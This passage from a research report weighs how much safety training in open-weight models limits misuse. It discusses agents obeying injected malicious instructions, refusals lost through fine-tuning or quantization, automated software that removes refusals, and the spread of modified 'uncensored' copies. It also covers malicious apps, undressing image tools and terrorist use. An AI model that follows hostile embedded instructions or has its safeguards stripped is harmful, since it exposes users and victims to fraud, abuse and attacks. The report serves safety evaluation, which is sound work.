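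Resistance to hostile text serves the user's interests more directly, since the attacker is someone else. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in a 2025 US government evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A person who gave such an agent access to their inbox would have been taking a considerable risk, even if they hadn't modified the model.

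GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI tried publicly known attacks and used an automated system to search for new ones suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models, which had their providers' protections switched on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so its resistance must have come from the model itself. This is good evidence that a downloaded model can protect its owner, and that some developers' models are much better at this than others. The tests can't show how much of GLM-5.2's advantage came from safety training and how much from its greater ability to follow a task.

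### Losing safety training by accident

Many apps run a version of the released model that someone has trained further or compressed. Either change can weaken refusals, even if it was not meant to affect safety. This makes it harder to say how much use still has the released model's protection.

Further training can severely weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that complied with none of the unsafe requests in a standard test, but with more than 52% after training on just 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. Training on a bank's customer letters could therefore be enough to cause this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes similar losses of safety in earlier studies, including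 one in which a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school mathematics.

It is not clear how often this happens. Hugging Face lists more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family alone, and nobody has tested a random sample of them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 public models derived from four small ones, but its main evaluation covered only 14. The researchers preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Such a sample can show that safety varies, but not how safe a typical business's model is.

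Compression is even more common. Most of the compressed models that SentinelLABS saw on exposed machines used 4-bit formats, which store each weight as one of 16 values. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed the same or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

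How much compression weakens refusals depends heavily on the format. In Kadadekar's tests, the 4-bit format that SentinelLABS found on 48% of the exposed machines never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. Most of the large drops came from two other kinds of 4-bit compression. Kadadekar tested no model much above seven billion parameters, and the worst drops were in a model with only one billion, so the larger models behind popular services may be less affected.

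Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit versions. In a test that pushed models hard to comply, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On prompts written to get round refusals, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. The third model showed no significant change in either test. Neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama 3.2 3B changed significantly when Kaya compressed them in the format commonly used at home.

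Lighter compression seems safer. The 8-bit versions in Kaya's study answered many individual prompts differently, but their overall rates of harmful answers did not change significantly. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use one in its own service. So even the developer's customers may not be using the most precise version of the weights, though the difference is probably small in this case.

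The earlier formula, which divided use into models as released and modified copies, needs to change in light of these results. In the earlier example, safety training prevented 320 cases of accidental harm because 80% of a million conversations kept its full benefit. If 30 of those 80 percentage points instead come from customised or compressed versions that have lost half of the benefit, the total falls to 260. A survey that counted only deliberately modified copies would miss this 60-case reduction in the harm prevented.

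### Records and trials that would settle the matter

Hosting companies could answer much of the question of how much use runs on models as released. OpenRouter already records which model handles each request. Aubakirova and colleagues could not see what people wrote, and relied on automatic labels for about 0.25% of requests to learn what the models were doing. A host could publish a few more totals without revealing any conversation: how many people used each model, how many of the models were customised or modified, how often each model refused, and what people did after a refusal. Counts of people would be more useful than counts of tokens, as the gateway figures show.

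Home use is harder to record. The makers of programs for running models locally could ask people to share only the name of the model they use. OpenRouter gives a discount to customers who share data, and a similar offer might attract volunteers. People who run modified copies would probably be less willing to take part, so the results would tend to overstate how many people use models as released, but they would still be useful as an upper limit.

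To measure the value of the default, an app could randomly assign its users to two versions of the same chat model that differ only in their safety training. Researchers would count unrequested harmful answers, successful attacks through hostile text, and wrongful refusals. At the invented rates from the earlier example, five cases per 10,000 conversations in one group and one in the other, they would need roughly 30,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same people had many of the conversations. *Beyond Simulations* drew on 20,000 real conversations, a large number for this kind of research, but at one case per 10,000, that many would contain only about two cases.

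No responsible app would give people in a suicidal crisis a model with its protections removed. For this group, researchers could instead compare the usual safety training with a stronger version. With users' consent, they could also replay past conversations through models with and without the protections and have clinicians judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Apps that admit teenagers should report teenagers' results separately, because a refusal that only annoys an adult might protect a fourteen-year-old, or might end the only conversation in which they had mentioned the problem.

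## What friction remains once modified copies circulate

In the effort-limit model, once someone publishes a modified copy, other misusers face only C, the effort of finding and running it, plus Q, any quality the copy has lost. R, the effort of removing the safety training, then matters only to the people who make the copies.

### How copies multiply

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the fullest account of the supply. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed republications, or about 2.4 for each original. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 republished them, but only 24% of the makers also republished.

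Many people make originals, and 61% of them published just one. Republishing is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of it. Other accounts republished one maker's 192 originals about 1,800 times. 10a Labs concludes that taking down an original hardly reduces the supply, because the copies are under other accounts and some are on other sites.

One of the three largest republishers, with 936 models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. 10a Labs writes that copies of the republisher's models persist elsewhere but doesn't count them. A popular model probably had several other compressed versions, and one surviving copy is enough to keep C low, but an obscure model might have had no others.

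Most of the models in this supply are fairly small. About 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters, which a good laptop can handle. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than 500 gigabytes, even if it were stored as compactly as gpt-oss. Someone who wants to use a modified copy of a model that large must rent powerful servers or find a business that offers the copy.

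Refusals still add some friction here. If a developer released a very large model without them, any company that hosted it would serve it that way by default. Because the released model refuses, a misuser has to find a host willing to run a modified copy. But 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a modified model and sells access to it. 10a Labs also found 110 apps whose documentation mentions a link to Telegram, a messaging service where people can talk to a modified model without installing it. Services like these can cut C from hours to minutes for someone who has never run a model at home.

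### What held back makers and what held back users

In November 2025, new software automated the removal of refusals. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and their number grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

10a Labs found 1,643 apps on GitHub that used a modified model, recommended one or chose one by default. The number of new apps rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the removal software appeared. 10a Labs links this growth to the expansion of a catalogue from which developers can install a model with one command. 43% of the apps mention that catalogue in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models, readily available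 in the catalogue, powers 30% of the apps.

These timings suggest that the effort required limited how many modified models people made, and that difficulty of access limited how many people used them. The jump in production when the work became easier supports the first claim fairly well, but the comparison probably overstates the effect. An average of 89 a month hides any growth during those 22 months, and Lin and colleagues found that new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Their category is much broader, but the rise suggests that supply was already growing.

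The new software also doesn't account for all the later originals. It produced 54% of those made in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, makers were producing about 155 a month by other means, still well above 89. Some of these may be unlabelled output of the same software, since 21% of all originals carried no sign of how they were made. Otherwise, something else was also raising production, such as a wider choice of models to modify.

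The claim about users is weaker. Software released in November cannot have started a rise that began in the summer, but that doesn't establish that easier access was the cause. AI coding assistants may have made every kind of app quicker to write, and more developers may have wanted to run models locally for reasons of cost or privacy. A fair test would compare these apps with others that used unmodified models from the same catalogue. If both groups grew about fivefold, the growth would not be specific to modified models.

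Modified copies may also have become easy to get because many people were already asking for them. The largest republisher takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

Apps are an imperfect measure of users. People who can write an app could probably have found a modified model without the catalogue. The 1,643 apps had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), or roughly seven each, so most of them probably had few users. The app figures are better evidence of what developers chose to build on than of how many people misused the models.

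Automation matters even if ease of access is what limits users, because it changes which models they can get without refusals. One account used the software to modify models from 72 families in 79 days. A misuser who would once have settled for a modified copy of an older model may now find a modified copy of a recent one. In the effort-limit model, this lowers Q more than it lowers C.

### How many of the apps are malicious

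10a Labs classified 411 of the apps, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It used that label for apps designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or for content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the rest as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless apps, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it uses a modified model.

By comparison, Lin and colleagues found only 14 malicious apps among 229, or 6%. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, not hacking. The two studies cover different periods and define malice differently, so the gap doesn't show that apps have become more dangerous.

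The studies also sorted the apps differently. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the repositories over seven days. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI classifier, did not check a sample by hand, and did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. Even moderate errors could more than double the reported share of malicious apps. If the true share were 10%, a classifier that caught every malicious app but wrongly flagged one in six of the others would report 25%.

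The same weakness affects the count of models. The classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5, examined 17,727 repositories on Hugging Face and rejected 30% as irrelevant, but nobody knows how many it sorted wrongly. A constant error rate would distort the totals more than the trends. However, 10a Labs found most of its candidates by keyword, so a trend could still be misleading if models made with the new software had more recognisable labels than earlier ones. On GitHub, the search returned at most 1,000 results per query, so the study probably missed many apps with Chinese or Japanese documentation.

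An app's stated purpose is also weak evidence of how people use it. Cybersecurity tools make up 16% of the apps, and a defender testing a company's network may want the same program as a thief. An app advertised for making malware may not work, and someone may use an ordinary chatbot to commit fraud. The 25% is a rough estimate of the share of apps that look malicious from their code and documentation, and it can't be converted into a number of crimes.

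### What criminals have used

The models identified by Lin and colleagues had about 179 million downloads in all, an average of 15,461 each, but this total greatly overstates demand for modified copies. Ten models account for about 85 million of the downloads. Seven of the ten, with nearly 73 million, are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, with no refusals removed. The average is also unrepresentative, since fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

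*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open models, warns that automated and repeated downloads also inflate the total, particularly for small models. One of EleutherAI's models in the top ten has only 125 million parameters but 5.7 million downloads. *The ATOM Report* also finds that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so they are probably better for ranking models than for counting users.

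The keyword search in the Future Internet article, which found about 43 million downloads, comes closer to counting downloads of modified copies, though it has its own errors. Lin and colleagues checked their classification more thoroughly than 10a Labs did, testing 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored and confirming that all of them were. But their category is broad and also includes models that aren't modified copies.

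Models that never had refusals matter for misuse. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty of them advertised applications, some of which the sellers said ran on GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's base models. A criminal who is content with a base model doesn't need a modified copy and isn't hindered by refusals in other developers' models. GPT-J is weak by current standards, so these advertisements suggest that either some criminals accept a large loss of quality or some sellers overstate what they offer.

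Of the 52 web services in the same study, 37 offered sexual role-play, 8 offered sexual stories, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one of these. About 71% also offered closed or safety-trained models. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom had created characters that involved child sexual abuse. The service had begun to remove these characters, and their creators had looked for ways around its rules. Customers of such services face hardly any friction because the operator has already found and installed the model and put it behind a web page.

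### Image tools that need no modification

Some of the clearest evidence of misuse comes from image models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports an experiment by AI Forensics, the watchdog whose tests of image-editing models on Hugging Face helped to prompt official complaints. Hugging Face lets people publish web tools that run a model on its servers, which visitors can use free with one click. AI Forensics published several tools that appeared to edit images. The tools recorded each visitor's request and returned an error message instead of an image.

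In one week, the tools received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% of them were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Another AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They judged that 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure. Most of the people in the pictures seemed to be private individuals, though the researchers could not tell how many were real.

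Few of the tools visitors normally use would have stopped them. AI Forensics had an AI model read the code of popular tools on the site, and only 3% showed any sign of checking their output. None checked the request or the uploaded picture. Most of the editing models it tested also complied as released, so users wouldn't need modified copies of those.

These results fit the prediction that misuse is common where it takes almost no effort. However, the experiment had no comparison group of visitors who met a refusal, so it can't show how many people a refusal would have turned away. It also counted requests rather than people, and someone who received an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the tools for sexual use. But the figure could be far too high as an estimate of what people in general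 want from image editors, because people who want to remove a background can use any mainstream editor, while those whom mainstream editors refuse must look elsewhere.

These tools take little effort to use because they run on Hugging Face's servers, so the company could add friction without changing anyone's weights. An August update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a tool can produce such images. Blocking the tools would lead some users to set up copies on their own machines, which takes more effort, but it would not affect people who already have a local copy.

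A new EU law may provide a better test. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, subject to formal approval by member governments. If ease of access matters, requests and complaints should fall more in the EU than elsewhere once companies enforce the ban. If people switch to other services or private copies, complaints from victims should hardly change, even where the public tools disappear.

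### What is known about terrorist use

Terrorists have used chatbots, but the best-known cases involve hosted ones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, reports that police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case in which ChatGPT helped someone build an explosive device. It adds that the perpetrator of a Canadian school shooting in February 2026 allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. It also cites a study that found that the extremist group Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

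By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI didn't necessarily cause those deaths, since some of the attackers might have done the same without it. The totals also don't show how many cases involved an open-weight model, let alone a modified copy.

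A modified copy on a private machine should appeal to terrorists, because no provider can read their messages or close their accounts. It would also refuse fewer requests. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two modified copies complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But someone who gets useful answers from an ordinary chatbot has little reason to look for anything else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely mostly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

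ChatGPT may appear so often in these cases partly because its use is easier for investigators to discover. A hosted service keeps records that police can request, while a model on a private computer may leave traces only on that computer. Suppose 60 attackers used hosted services and 40 used private models. If investigators discovered the AI use in 50% of the hosted cases and 5% of the private ones, they would record 30 hosted cases and two private ones. Hosted services would then account for 94% of known cases but 60% of actual ones.

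ChatGPT also has far more users than any modified copy, so it would appear in the record more often even if investigators discovered every case. Its use in an attack doesn't prove that its refusals failed, because the attacker may have asked ordinary questions that no reasonable safeguard would block. Modified copies rarely appear in the record, but terrorists may use them more often than that suggests, because those careful enough to avoid a hosted service are also likely to be harder to catch.

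### Did safeguards hold novices up?

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know who used which model. Several trials published in 2026 tested whether AI helps people with little training do work that could contribute to a weapon, but they offer only limited evidence about refusals.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading hosted models with novices who had only the internet, on difficult biology questions and computer-based problems. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Of the participants who had the models, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards.

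That last figure could have missed some refusals, because the researchers used AI to look for signs of difficulty in what participants had written, and not everyone who met a refusal would necessarily have mentioned it. The questions came from tests of biological knowledge, and many may not have been the kind that developers want a model to refuse. The study had only 57 participants, and they could switch models when one was unhelpful. It is fair evidence that safeguards on hosted models in mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from doing this kind of work, but weaker evidence about openly harmful requests.

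Zhang and colleagues also observe that refusals often hinder dual-use work less than plausible wrong answers do. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined person looks for another route, whereas someone who believes a wrong answer may waste days on it. This supports the idea that a refusal can send people to a modified copy. But replacing refusals with deliberately misleading answers would be dangerous, because a student or a doctor might believe them too.

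In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, either with leading AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and in a later analysis that pooled the results, its estimated success on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have helped modestly or not at all.

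Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial can't show whether those filters slow novices down. It does help estimate how much harm the filters could prevent, because blocking a model's help prevents little harm if the unfiltered model barely helps a novice in the laboratory. Models have become much more capable since mid-2025, however, and may now help novices more than they did in the trial. Because so few participants finished, the trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit.

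A trial at Amazon comes closest to measuring the effect of safety measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, without carrying out any part of them. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

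To count as material help, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then gave the model additional safety training and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

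This suggests that safeguards can reduce the help novices get from a model they cannot modify. But Amazon changed the training and the filters together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Their separate effects matter for open-weight models because anyone who holds the weights can leave out the filters. A result below the threshold also doesn't mean the model gave no help.

None of these trials compared a released model with a modified copy of it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a review of such research, finds few experiments on harmful uses of AI and criticises the existing ones for small samples and missing controls. A better trial would give novices a harmless task that models usually refuse. One group would have only the internet, another the released model and a third the modified copy. Researchers could let the group with the released model look for other models,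 and record how many gave up, how many found a modified copy and how long it took. Those times would directly measure C.

### Records and comparisons that would settle it

Incident records would be much more useful if they included the exact model and version, who was running it, whether it refused, and what the person did next. "The suspect used AI" could describe a hosted chatbot, a released model on a laptop or a modified copy. Investigators could also examine the seized computers of a random sample of people convicted of fraud or image abuse, to avoid relying on cases that come to light through a provider's records. If most had used unmodified released models that never refused them, the spread of modified copies would explain little of the harm.

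Researchers should also measure how long it takes for a modified copy of each new model to appear. Safety training may deter more people before then, because they would have to remove it themselves. Let T be the number of days a model stays useful to misusers, and D the number of days before someone publishes a good modified copy. If refusals prevent a units of harm a day before the copy appears and b units a day afterwards, then:

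harm prevented by friction = D × a + (T − D) × b

Suppose T is 300 days, a is 6 and b is 1. With a delay of 30 days, friction prevents 450 units of harm. If automation cuts the delay to three days, friction prevents 315 units. In this example, most of the benefit comes from people whom refusals still deter after a modified copy is available. If b were zero, the same change would cut the benefit from 180 units to 18. The dates of release and first modification are public for many models, and researchers with the deduplicated download records behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* could work out how quickly people began to use each copy. Estimating b would still require evidence about what people do once a copy is available.

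Comparing models released with and without safety training would provide some of that evidence. Llama 2's chat models were trained to refuse some requests, while Mistral's first instruction-following model, released soon afterwards, was not. Counts of modified copies can't show which was easier to misuse, because a model without refusals hardly needs modifying. Llama accounts for 52% of the modified models that 10a Labs traced to Western developers, and Mistral's models account for 15%.

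Researchers would need to compare each model family's share of recorded misuse with its share of ordinary use, among models of similar size, quality and age. If safety training adds lasting friction, models released without it should account for a larger share of misuse than of ordinary use. If the two shares are about equal for models released with and without safety training, modified copies have probably removed most of the difference.
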